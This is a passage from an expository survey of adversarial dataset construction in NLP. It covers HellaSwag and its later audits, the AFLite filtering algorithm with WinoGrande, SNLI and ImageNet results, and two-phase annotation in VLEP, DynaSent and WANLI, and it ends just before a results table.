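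They repaired the video questions over several rounds of human checking. In each round, they kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. Human accuracy on these questions rose to 94%, though BERT's rose as well. They then kept the 70,000 contexts on which the workers' choices were clearest. The high human score on HellaSwag is thus partly a product of selection. These are the two benchmarks side by side, with accuracy in per cent:

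| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | LSTM | GPT |
| Discriminator | Four stylistic models | BERT-Large |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Five people voting | 88.0 | 95.6 |

HellaSwag was hard for every model of its time, including those not used in the filtering. To estimate how it would hold up against stronger models, Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT-Base and then tested BERT-Large, which scored 63%. They took this as a sign that a model stronger than the one used for filtering would do better but still not solve the task. Extrapolating from the models of 2019, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics card unless methods improved.

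Methods have since improved. *Think Twice*, a technical report from October 2026, gives HellaSwag scores for small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) before any instruction training: 75.0% for Olmo 3 7B, 79.4% for Qwen3 8B, 80.4% for Qwen3.5 9B and 81.0% for Granite 4.1 8B. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had already reached 92% in 2025 when it could compare all four options.

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually and proposed building a successor each time with the best generator and discriminator available. This plan works only while generators still make mistakes that people can spot. Others have changed the method. For its Chinese version of HellaSwag, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) first screened out machine-written options that might also be correct, then had people choose the most confusing of the rest. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) gave the generator's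 style as one reason why *WINOGRANDE* uses questions written by people and filters them with AFLite, which removes whole items instead of replacing answers.

### Later audits of HellaSwag

On its *HellaSwag* page, Epoch AI says the benchmark resists the shallow heuristics of earlier models "by construction". Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *What the HellaSwag?*, using all 10,042 questions in the validation set. Most people use that set because the builders did not release the test set's answers.

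They first had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label every question for faults. It found at least one nonsensical wrong option in 84.5% of the questions and a nonsensical right option in 1.5%. For grammatical errors, the figures were 39.4% and 6.1%. Each question has three wrong options and only one right one, but if wrong options had grammatical errors only as often as right ones, about 17% of questions would have such an error in a wrong option. One would expect this gap if the generator's style had survived the filter. However, Claude had access to the intended answer and may have judged the other options more harshly.

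The labels also depend heavily on the labeler. Claude labeled 21.1% of the questions as having more than one equally good answer, and its answer differed from the gold label in 3.7%. When Chizhov and colleagues repeated the labeling with Gemini 2.5 Flash for a revised version, these figures fell to 8.0% and 1.1%, while the share with language errors in a wrong option rose to 68.6%. They also had two people label 100 questions. The two agreed about language errors in the wrong options on 73% of the questions, but agreed about whether any wrong option was implausible on only 40%, and they hardly ever named the same alternatives as equally good. Edwin Chen had earlier estimated, from 300 questions, that 36% contained some error. HellaSwag clearly has many badly written wrong answers, but the number of questions with more than one right answer remains uncertain.

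The second part of the audit took the context away. In the video questions, the models still saw the first words of the sentence they had to complete. Most models chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Chizhov and colleagues also had the two largest models read all four options and name one. The accuracies without context below are sums of the shares they report, so they may be off by a point:

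| Model and method | With context | Without context | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, probability | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, probability | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B, probability | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, naming an option | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, naming an option | 86% | 50% | 50% |

On average, 68% of choices stayed the same, and replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without the context, which would almost never happen by guessing. Memorised test answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, since many of the unchanged choices were wrong.

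Unlike BERT in 2018, a model that picks the most probable ending can benefit from the generator's mistakes without training on the benchmark, because garbled text is improbable after any context. Llama 3.2 1B answered 65% of questions correctly when a wrong option contained language errors, but 52% when the right option did. Length is another clue, as the same model scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was. Qwen 2.5 32B, which answered by naming an option, scored 93% whether the language errors were in a wrong option or the right one.

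Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not measure commonsense reasoning accurately and that nobody should use it in its current form. Their evidence shows that scores on it are inflated, but not that the context hardly matters. The context added 15 to 36 points for the models in the table, and when a model picks the same ending with and without it, the context may have confirmed that choice. Models that succeed without the context are also not always relying on style, since they can sometimes reconstruct what is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), four language models guessed the question from the options and then answered it. On HellaSwag, three of them did better this way than when they chose directly.

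Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag as a replacement for HellaSwag. It contains the 1,525 questions left after they removed those with language errors, doubtful answers or very uneven option lengths, and those that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the context. Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and smaller models scored lower. The smaller models scored below chance without the context, partly because the last filter had removed questions that these same models could answer without it.

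## Removing predictable examples with AFLite

GoldenSwag was built by removing whole questions that models answered too easily. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a general method for removing such examples. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to build WinoGrande. Le Bras and colleagues then developed its theory and applied it to SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unlike the loop behind HellaSwag, AFLite needs no machine-written answers and does not retrain a large model in every round. However, it can only improve a dataset by deleting examples, so the dataset shrinks.

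### Representation bias and predictability scores

Suppose a language model has turned every example into a list of numbers, its features. One can then train simple classifiers to predict the labels from these features and test them on examples they have not seen. Le Bras and colleagues call the accuracy that such classifiers reach the representation bias of the dataset. To define it, they draw a random test part T from the dataset S, train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on T. The representation bias is the expected accuracy over all such draws:

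R(S) = E_T [ (1/|T|) Σ f_T(i) ]

The sum runs over the examples i in T, and f_T(i) is 1 if the classifier trained without T predicts the label of i correctly and 0 otherwise. The value also depends on the features and on the family of classifiers, which are usually linear. The aim is to find the subset with the lowest R among all subsets of the original data with at least n examples.

This accuracy splits into one term per example. If every T has the same size and is equally likely, each example lands in T equally often. One can therefore average over the draws for each example first, and over the examples afterwards:

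R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i), where p(i) = E_T [ f_T(i) | i ∈ T ]

The sum now runs over all of S. The term p(i) is the predictability score of example i, which is how often classifiers that weren't trained on the example predict its label correctly. A dataset of three examples with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a representation bias of 0.7.

Each example's score depends on which other examples are in the dataset, because the classifiers learn from them. Every deletion changes the remaining scores, so deleting the highest-scoring examples all at once doesn't solve the problem. Finding the best subset would mean comparing every possible one, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 examples out of just 40.

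AFLite uses a greedy approximation. It scores all the examples, deletes a batch of the most predictable ones, and scores the rest again. Le Bras and colleagues also describe deleting one example at a time, or drawing the batch at random with probabilities proportional to the scores. They note that any of these methods could be improved by accounting for how each deletion would change the other scores, though this would require more training. They did not compare the methods, so their work doesn't show how far the greedy result is from the best subset.

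### The algorithm step by step

1. Train a language model on a small slice of the data, then discard that slice.
2. Run the remaining examples through this warm-up model once and save its internal representation of each, called an embedding. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part of size t and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings in the training part and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this m times, with a new random split each time.
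4. For each example, divide the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions. This is its predictability score.
5. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but spare any that score below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to the target size n.

Suppose an example falls into the held-out part in 8 of the splits, and 7 of the 8 classifiers from those splits predict its label correctly. Its score is 7/8 = 0.875. With τ = 0.75, AFLite deletes it in this round unless k or more examples score higher. If only 5 classifiers had been right, its score would have been 0.625, and AFLite would have kept it for at least this round.

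Discarding the slice in step 1 matters because a model's embeddings of its own training examples partly reflect memorised labels, which would make those examples look more predictable than they are. Sakaguchi and colleagues and Le Bras and colleagues used these settings:

| | WinoGrande | SNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits per round (m) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Size of the training part (t) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 32,700 |
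| Most examples deleted per round (k) | 500 | 10,000 | 33,600 |
| Threshold (τ) | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |

Because the training-set size t stays the same while the dataset shrinks, the scores become noisier. At the start of the WinoGrande run, each question was held out in about 50 of the 64 splits. By the end, about 70 rounds later, each remaining question was held out in only about 12, so chance had more influence on which questions AFLite removed.

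### Which predictions count as bias

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data containing a bias they had planted. The data were points in two classes arranged as concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, and gave the rest random noise. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it. The score of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed most of the planted bias and left the real task largely solvable.

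This test suits the method unusually well because the linear classifier could not solve the real task, so it could succeed only by using the planted features. On SNLI, the embeddings came from the last layer of a RoBERTa model that had already trained on a tenth of the dataset, about 55,000 pairs. A linear classifier on top of them does much the same job as the model's own output layer. It will be right where RoBERTa has picked up a shortcut, but also where RoBERTa has learned to draw the inference, and the predictability score does not separate the two. Experiments on real data are therefore needed to show whether AFLite mainly removes examples that can be solved by shortcuts.

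### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a larger dataset modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts wrote mostly in pairs of near-identical "twins". In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). Nearly every word in a pair occurs once with each answer, so word associations should not help a model choose between them. Language models had still reached about 90% accuracy on a variant of WSC by 2019, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether shortcuts explained the score.

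The researchers paid crowdworkers to write 77,000 new questions in twin pairs. To reduce repetition, each pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Three other workers then checked every question. The researchers kept the 53,000 questions that a majority answered correctly, that had one clearly better answer, and that could not be answered from the words around the gap alone.

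Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these questions, discarded those questions, and used the model to compute embeddings for the other 47,000. AFLite cut the 47,000 to 12,282, about a quarter, which were divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. The researchers then returned more than 31,000 of the deleted questions to the training set, so only the development and test sets are fully filtered. This brought the training set to 40,938 questions and the whole dataset to 43,972.

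With the large training set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test and BERT 64.9%, while the majority vote of three people scored 94.0%. A RoBERTa model given only the words near and after the gap scored 50.0%, which is chance level, so simple associations with those words no longer helped.

The deleted questions often share a pattern of positive and negative words. In one pair, William can climb only beginners' walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak or very strong. A model can answer both by matching "weak" with "beginner" and "strong" with "advanced". No single word predicts the answer, and a filter based on how often words occur with each label hardly reduced the separation between the two answer classes in RoBERTa's embeddings. AFLite nearly eliminated this separation, which is expected because it filtered on those same embeddings. It can be hard to say what counts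 as a shortcut, since knowing that strong climbers take on harder walls is the kind of common sense the benchmark is meant to test.

A footnote in their paper gives further reason to doubt that the deleted questions taught models only shortcuts. BERT and RoBERTa scored at chance when trained on only the 9,248 surviving questions. Yet RoBERTa reached 74.7% on the same test after training on 10,234 questions from the full training set, most of which AFLite had deleted. Something it learned from the easy questions helped on the hard ones, perhaps common sense, a shortcut that had survived the filter, or just a clearer idea of the task. In the data-map experiments on WinoGrande, models failed to learn without some easy examples, which fits the last explanation.

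### Cues and faults among WinoGrande's survivors

AFLite scores each question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a count of 56%. Losing a twin removes the original protection against word associations, because the remaining question's words then occur with only one answer.

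Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, found signs that the questions without twins are easier. Their RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, scored 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the 568 questions that still had a twin, which implies about 84% on the other 699. They suspected that some of those 699 questions contain artifacts, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

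Elazar and colleagues also looked for shortcuts among the remaining pairs by cutting both candidates out of the sentence, which leaves text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model got credit only when it answered both twins correctly, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 31.1% on WinoGrande and 40.4% on the original WSC, a difference they presume AFLite explains. The WinoGrande result is only about 17 pairs above chance, and a second version of the model, trained differently, scored below chance. The test gives only weak evidence that shortcuts remain in the pairs, and stronger evidence that WinoGrande has fewer of them than the expert-written WSC.

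Reading the questions that AFLite kept reveals clearer faults. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, after which one of them has "terrible nerves". "Nerves" is associated with "anxiety" in ordinary text, so association alone gives the answer. In another question, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", and the sentence itself contains the answer. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard to understand at all. AFLite has no way to reject a question for being confusing, and it is especially likely to keep one if the confusion also makes the recorded answer hard to predict.

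WinoGrande did not stay difficult for long. Extrapolating from RoBERTa's results, Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of that time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. By March 2021, UNICORN, a model trained on a collection of datasets, led the public leaderboard with 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores for later general language models, including 80.2% for the largest LLaMA 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, which saw only a few examples of the task.

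### Scores on SNLI and ImageNet

On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and they filtered the development set as well. As a control for size, they also trained models on 92,000 pairs chosen at random. Accuracies are in per cent:

| | All data | Random 92,000 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
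| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Human agreement with the gold label | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Before filtering, RoBERTa agreed with the gold labels more often than individual annotators did, but after filtering it was 15 points behind them. RoBERTa lost 30 points, and the random subset shows that only about 4 of them came from having less training data. The last column differs from the others in both the training and the test data, so the table doesn't show how many of the remaining 26 points come from a harder test. Some probably come from training on only the examples that survived filtering, which in WinoGrande's case kept RoBERTa at chance.

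Repeated rounds of filtering left clearly harder examples than a single pass. When Le Bras and colleagues had one model delete the most predictable examples all at once, leaving a dataset of the same size, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. The selecting model mattered too. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the examples kept using embeddings from ESIM, an older and weaker model, and 71.4% on those kept using BERT's embeddings. A weak model can therefore find examples that are hard for a stronger one, but not as many as a stronger selecting model can.

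The other datasets followed the same pattern. RoBERTa's score fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, while BERT's fell further on both, to 55.8% and 63.5%. On ImageNet, AFLite kept 40% of the images. The image classifier EfficientNet-B7, which had supplied the embeddings, scored 84.4% when trained on all the images, 78.8% when trained on a random 40%, and 63.5% when trained and tested on the images AFLite kept. The score of ResNet-152, a classifier with a different architecture, fell from 80.6% to 53.3%, compared with 71.0% for a random 40%.

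### Shortcuts that remain

Partial-input baselines fell on all three language datasets but stayed above chance. The figures are for RoBERTa, and chance assumes that the labels are balanced:

| | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis only | 33 | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| QNLI, answer sentence only | 50 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, about two fifths of the baseline's advantage over chance remained after filtering. On QNLI, about two thirds remained, even though RoBERTa's score with the full input had dropped by 16 points. The SNLI figure may be too high as a measure of the remaining bias, because AFLite kept many more neutral examples than contradictions. A model that always answers "neutral" would score above 33% on the remaining examples without using any clue in the text. The filter may also have left shortcuts that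 need both sentences.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, compared AFLite with a filter aimed at known cues. They used a 790-question version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, but not on the questions. They measured leakage by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one. The AUC on the full benchmark was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance.

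Their own method, Audit-Prune, repeatedly deletes the pair that most strengthens the link between these features and the truth, and retrains the classifier after each deletion. It then restores any pairs it can without pushing the AUC above a set limit. With 476 pairs left, the AUC was 0.528 after Audit-Prune, 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 in a random subset. AFLite discarded 40% of the pairs but removed only about half of the leakage from these six features.

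The comparison is biased towards Audit-Prune because that method minimises the score that Namjoo and colleagues report, and because AFLite may have removed other cues that the six features do not capture. Still, a builder who already knows the cue will lose fewer examples by targeting it. AFLite is more useful for patterns nobody has thought of, such as the matching of positive and negative words in WinoGrande. Neither method distinguishes legitimate cues from illegitimate ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation, for example, often belongs in the true answer to a question about a misconception.

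### Results on out-of-distribution tests

For their out-of-distribution tests, Le Bras and colleagues trained models on the survivors of a milder filter, which left 182,000 SNLI pairs. The clearest gains came on HANS, a test for models that assume a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. "The lawyer saw the doctor", for example, does not entail "The doctor saw the lawyer". The hypothesis may reuse the premise's words in any order (lexical overlap), repeat an unbroken run of them (subsequence) or repeat a complete grammatical unit (constituent). These are RoBERTa's accuracies, averaged over five training runs:

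| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 survivors | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

RoBERTa scored higher when trained on the examples AFLite kept than when trained on the random subset or the full dataset, even though AFLite kept only a third of the data. One likely reason is that the premise and hypothesis shared more words in the pairs AFLite deleted than in those it kept, so RoBERTa was less likely to learn to treat overlap as a sign of entailment. But the correct answer to all these test items is "not entailed", so a model that had only become less likely to predict entailment in general would also score higher. The constituent result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

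Other tests showed little improvement. On a hand-written diagnostic set and a set of stress tests with distracting text and spelling errors, training on the survivors gave scores from about two points above to almost three points below those from the full data. On questions that require world knowledge, the random subset did best, scoring 56.4% against 53.9% for the survivors. RoBERTa did benefit on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool a model. Training first on the survivors instead of all of SNLI raised its score by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points after further training on each of that dataset's three rounds. That experiment had no random subset for comparison and no repeated runs.

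Le Bras and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% when trained on the images AFLite kept, 8.5% when trained on a random subset of the same size, and 20.6% when trained on all of ImageNet. Selecting images with AFLite helped slightly at equal size, but far less than keeping all the images did. AFLite may therefore help to build a test set even where it would be a poor way to prepare training data.

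### Easy examples that deserve a place

Human disagreement with SNLI's gold labels nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples, and suggest that future methods aim to leave human performance unchanged.

AFLite removes some simple, correct inferences that an inference benchmark should include, as the AFLite paper's samples from SNLI show. It deleted a pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". It also deleted a pair whose premise describes a little girl with a hat sitting in the sand and whose hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat".

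Some of the surviving examples are good replacements. In one, a model needs more than word matching to conclude that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight. But another describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" and the gold label "neutral". Many readers would call this entailment, and a model that gives that answer is marked wrong.

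On ImageNet, the filter kept pictures such as a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses, and deleted many that look alike. Le Bras and colleagues regard the more varied set as a more accurate benchmark for image classification. It is better at exposing a classifier that recognizes objects only in their standard view. However, a classifier's score of 63.5% on these images is a poor guide to how often it would be right on ordinary photographs, most of which show things in their usual poses.

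## Two-phase annotation, where the first batch trains the model that steers the second

AFLite filters a dataset only after people have written and checked every example. Two-phase annotation uses the selecting model earlier, so that its scores guide the annotation after the first batch.

### The procedure and its choices

1. Annotate a seed batch in the ordinary way.
2. Train the selecting model on it.
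3. Use this model to score a pool of unlabelled items, or each new example as a worker submits it.
4. Have people label the chosen items, or rewrite the rejected ones, without seeing the model's guess.
5. Have other people check the labels, and discard items on which they can't agree.
6. Split the result into training, development and test sets, and record which phase each example came from.

The seed batch must be large enough for the model's uncertainty to be informative. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) describes a model that first learned the task from synthetic data. Adding 200 pairs chosen by the model's uncertainty gave a macro F1 of 84.6, compared with 83.5 for 200 random pairs. Without the synthetic data, random selection did better than selection by uncertainty. Macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, where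 F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (the share of true items found).

The selecting model's input determines which easy examples it finds. A model given only part of each example mostly finds cues in that part, while one given the whole example also finds examples that are simply easy, as AFLite did.

A strict threshold, such as requiring the model to be wrong, yields harder items, but they cost more to collect and more of them are mislabeled. Including some randomly chosen items lets the builder estimate how models do on ordinary data and check whether selection had any effect. If the test set comes only from the second phase, its scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary data. If it mixes both phases, the overall score depends on the proportions, so the builder should also report a score for each phase.

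There is good evidence for hiding the model's guess from annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotes from community discussions, with or without suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The models scored higher when tested against these labels. In a two-phase benchmark, the same effect would turn some of the selecting model's mistakes into gold labels.

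Builders who mainly want to save labour do show annotators the model's guess. For *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a dataset of shadows in overhead images, a model trained on first-phase labels made the second phase about four times as fast. The builders randomly chose one of three model designs for each batch of 100 images so that annotators would not pick up a single model's mistakes. They did not use the model to select hard images.

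### VLEP: making writers revise easy wrong answers

Lei and colleagues built VLEP to test whether a model can predict what happens next in a video. A worker watched a subtitled clip of 60 to 90 seconds, marked and summarised an event in it, and wrote two continuations, one more likely than the other. The model must pick the more likely one. Three other people ranked the continuations, and the researchers kept an example if at least three of the four people, counting the writer, agreed.

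The first phase produced 6,458 examples from television series such as *Friends* and *House*. Many of the unlikely continuations relied on negation or rudeness. For instance, after Amy reads a text message, she "says nothing at all to her friends", and after Chandler learns that Joey has used his toothbrush, he punches Joey in the face. A RoBERTa-base model that read only the two continuations scored 75.34% on held-out first-phase examples, where chance is 50%. A second model that also read the summary of the event scored 76.68%, so the summary helped very little.

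Both models then steered the second phase. Whenever a worker submitted an example, the system picked one of the two at random and computed p_m and p_l, its probabilities for the more likely and the less likely continuation. The worker had to rewrite the less likely one if

p_m − p_l > 0.1,

and could be asked to do so twice. If the two probabilities add up to 1, this rule demands a rewrite whenever the right answer gets more than 0.55. Writers therefore didn't have to fool the model, only to leave it close to undecided. Lei and colleagues chose this softer rule because the models were imperfect and they did not want to push people into writing bizarre events. They included the model with the summary to catch wrong answers that flatly contradict the event, such as Howard denying a trait he has just claimed to have.

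By this rule, 59% of first attempts were too easy, and 31% of the examples were still too easy after rewriting. The second phase yielded 7,905 verified examples at $1.70 each, or about $13,400 in total. The average over all human-written examples was $1.10, which implies that a first-phase example cost about $0.37.

The other half of VLEP has no newly written wrong answers. Each of these examples reuses the right continuation of another clip as its wrong answer. An algorithm matched clips and continuations to maximise the total of

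λ(relevance − 0.1 × similarity),

where relevance measures how well the borrowed continuation fits the clip, and similarity how close it is to the true one. The factor λ is 1 if both come from the same source, such as one series, and 0.5 otherwise, because a character from another series would give the answer away.

Lei and colleagues trained new models on the whole dataset and reported test accuracy, in per cent, for each part:

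| Input to the model | First phase | Second phase | Reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations only | 74.20 | 59.62 | 50.00 |
| Continuations and video | 69.21 | 59.19 | 54.34 |
| Continuations and dialogue | 70.70 | 61.53 | 67.60 |
| All three | 70.59 | 63.26 | 68.37 |

The baseline without video or dialogue scores 14.6 points lower on the second phase than on the first, and keeps about two fifths of its advantage over chance. It had also trained on second-phase examples, so it had the opportunity to learn any new cues the writers had introduced. This makes the result more convincing than a low score for the original selecting models would be.

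The last row shows a more important improvement. Adding the video and dialogue lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on first-phase examples but raised it by 3.6 points on second-phase examples, so knowing what had happened in the clip helped a model only in the second phase.

The rewriting may not account for all of the change, because YouTube vlogs supplied 44% of the second-phase examples and none of the first-phase ones. Lei and colleagues do not report the two sources separately. They show that the words most typical of unlikely continuations in the first phase, such as "throws" and "face", became less typical in the second. But they tracked only words from the top of the first-phase list, so other words may have taken their place.

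Reusing answers removed the cue completely, because every continuation in that half is the right answer to some clip. It also made the wrong answers easier for a model given the dialogue to reject. Dialogue added 17.6 points on those examples but only 1.9 points on second-phase examples.

VLEP's official test set mixes all three kinds of example. The baseline given only the continuations gets nearly three quarters of the first-phase questions right, but it scores 58.09% overall, which looks close to chance. The best model scored 67.46%, and people scored 90.5% on a sample of 400.

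### DynaSent: finding probable errors in existing reviews

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base on five existing sentiment datasets, which took the place of a first annotation phase, and called the result Model 0.

The researchers took new sentences from about 8 million reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. The sentences had no labels, but every review had a star rating. The researchers looked for sentences that Model 0 called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews, and made these half of their sample.

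A star rating is a rough substitute for a label, because an angry customer may still praise the food. Five workers therefore labelled each sentence as positive, negative, mixed or neutral (no sentiment), and a majority label needed three votes. The researchers dropped workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and had other people redo their items. Over the round, 47% of the sentences had a positive, negative or neutral majority label that differed from Model 0's prediction. One was "I was very mistaken, it was much more!", which Model 0 called negative and four of the five workers called positive.

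From the labelled sentences, Potts and colleagues built development and test sets of 3,600 sentences each. The three classes are equally common, at least four workers agreed on every label, and the star rating does not help predict the label. Potts and colleagues also chose the sentences so that Model 0 scores exactly at chance. It still gets a third of them right, so the sets do not consist only of its failures. Because its score was fixed by design, it does not measure how hard the sentences are for other models or for people.

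For the second round, they trained Model 1 on the new sentences together with the old datasets. Workers on Dynabench then tried to write sentences that Model 1 would get wrong, and about 19% of the results did fool it. Model 1 was harder to fool, some workers misunderstood the goal, and many wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label that the model could not give. The researchers again composed the test set, this time of 720 sentences, so that the current model scored at chance. These are macro F1 scores on the test sets:

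| Test set | Model 0 | Model 1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 72.2 | 72.7 | – |
| Yelp | 79.7 | 73.1 | – |
| Amazon | 76.6 | 72.5 | – |
| DynaSent, round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| DynaSent, round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 90.0 |

The human scores are cautious estimates, because they count every worker who disagreed with the majority as wrong. In round 1, 614 of the 1,280 workers never disagreed with the majority.

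Round 1 was hard for Model 0 but not for the same kind of network trained on similar sentences. One reason is that "neutral" had changed meaning. Model 0 had learned the label largely from three-star reviews, many of which mix praise and complaint, while the DynaSent workers had a separate option for mixed sentiment. When Potts and colleagues had workers relabel the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the workers labeled only 44 of its 229 neutral sentences as neutral. Some of Model 0's apparent errors therefore reflect a different definition rather than a failure to understand the sentence. The researchers also expected the new definition to lower Model 1's accuracy somewhat on the older test sets, and its scores on Yelp and Amazon did fall.

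Round 2 was hard mainly for Model 1. The older Model 0 scored 23 points higher on it, although Model 1 had seen far more relevant training data. In *Emotions are Subtle*, Mohanty, Goyal and Dotterweich (2021) later trained RoBERTa-base on both rounds, and it reached a macro F1 of 81.0 on round 1 and 70.3 on round 2. The round 2 score is still well below the human estimate, so the sentences are difficult, but much less so than Model 1's score suggests.

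### WANLI: writing new examples from ambiguous old ones

In the third case, a language model writes the second-phase examples and people label them. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started with MultiNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it. They used a data map to select the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs as seeds, leaving out the telephone conversations.

For each seed, the researchers found the four pairs with the same label whose internal representations in RoBERTa were most similar to the seed's. These groups often shared a type of reasoning. In one group, the seed goes from a 5 per cent chance that a part is free of defects to a 95 per cent chance that it has one, and the other pairs also involve complements. The researchers gave the five pairs to GPT-3 and asked it for another pair with the same relationship. GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats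 were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied" from this group.

They then wanted to keep the new pairs that were most ambiguous for RoBERTa. Since these pairs had no gold labels and RoBERTa had not trained on them, Liu and colleagues ran the saved copies of the model from every training epoch on each new pair and computed what they call the estimated max variability:

σᵢ = max over labels y of SD_e[ p_e(y | xᵢ) ]

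Here p_e(y | xᵢ) is the probability that the model saved after epoch e gives to label y, and SD_e is the standard deviation over the epochs. An invented pair shows how it works:

| Label | Probability after each of five epochs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 0.70, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Contradiction | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.02 |

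The pair's score is 0.27, the highest of the three. The pair counts as ambiguous because the model's predictions varied, regardless of which label is right.

To check the score, Liu and colleagues estimated the variability of 3,928 MultiNLI pairs held out of training, then compared the estimates with the same pairs' variability when a model trained on them. The correlation was 0.53, so the estimates account for just over a quarter of the variation, though Liu and colleagues call the correlation high. The filter probably removes many easy pairs without ranking the rest very precisely.

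The pool shrank as follows:

| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous seeds from MultiNLI | 98,176 |
| Usable output from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| After removing copies and malformed pairs | 287,241 |
| Half with the highest estimated variability | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by people | 118,724 |
| Final dataset | 107,885 |

Two workers reviewed each pair. They could discard it, label it as it stood, or revise it before labeling it. The researchers kept a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, because in trials people who edited freely reintroduced the familiar artifacts of NLI datasets. In the end, only 3.5% of the pairs contain a revision. If the two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. Each worker earned $0.12 per pair, which came to about $0.26 for each pair in the final dataset. GPT-3 cost $678 in total.

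Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI and on several versions of MultiNLI, and tested it on eight NLI datasets from other sources. The last four columns use about 103,000 training pairs each, and accuracies are in per cent:

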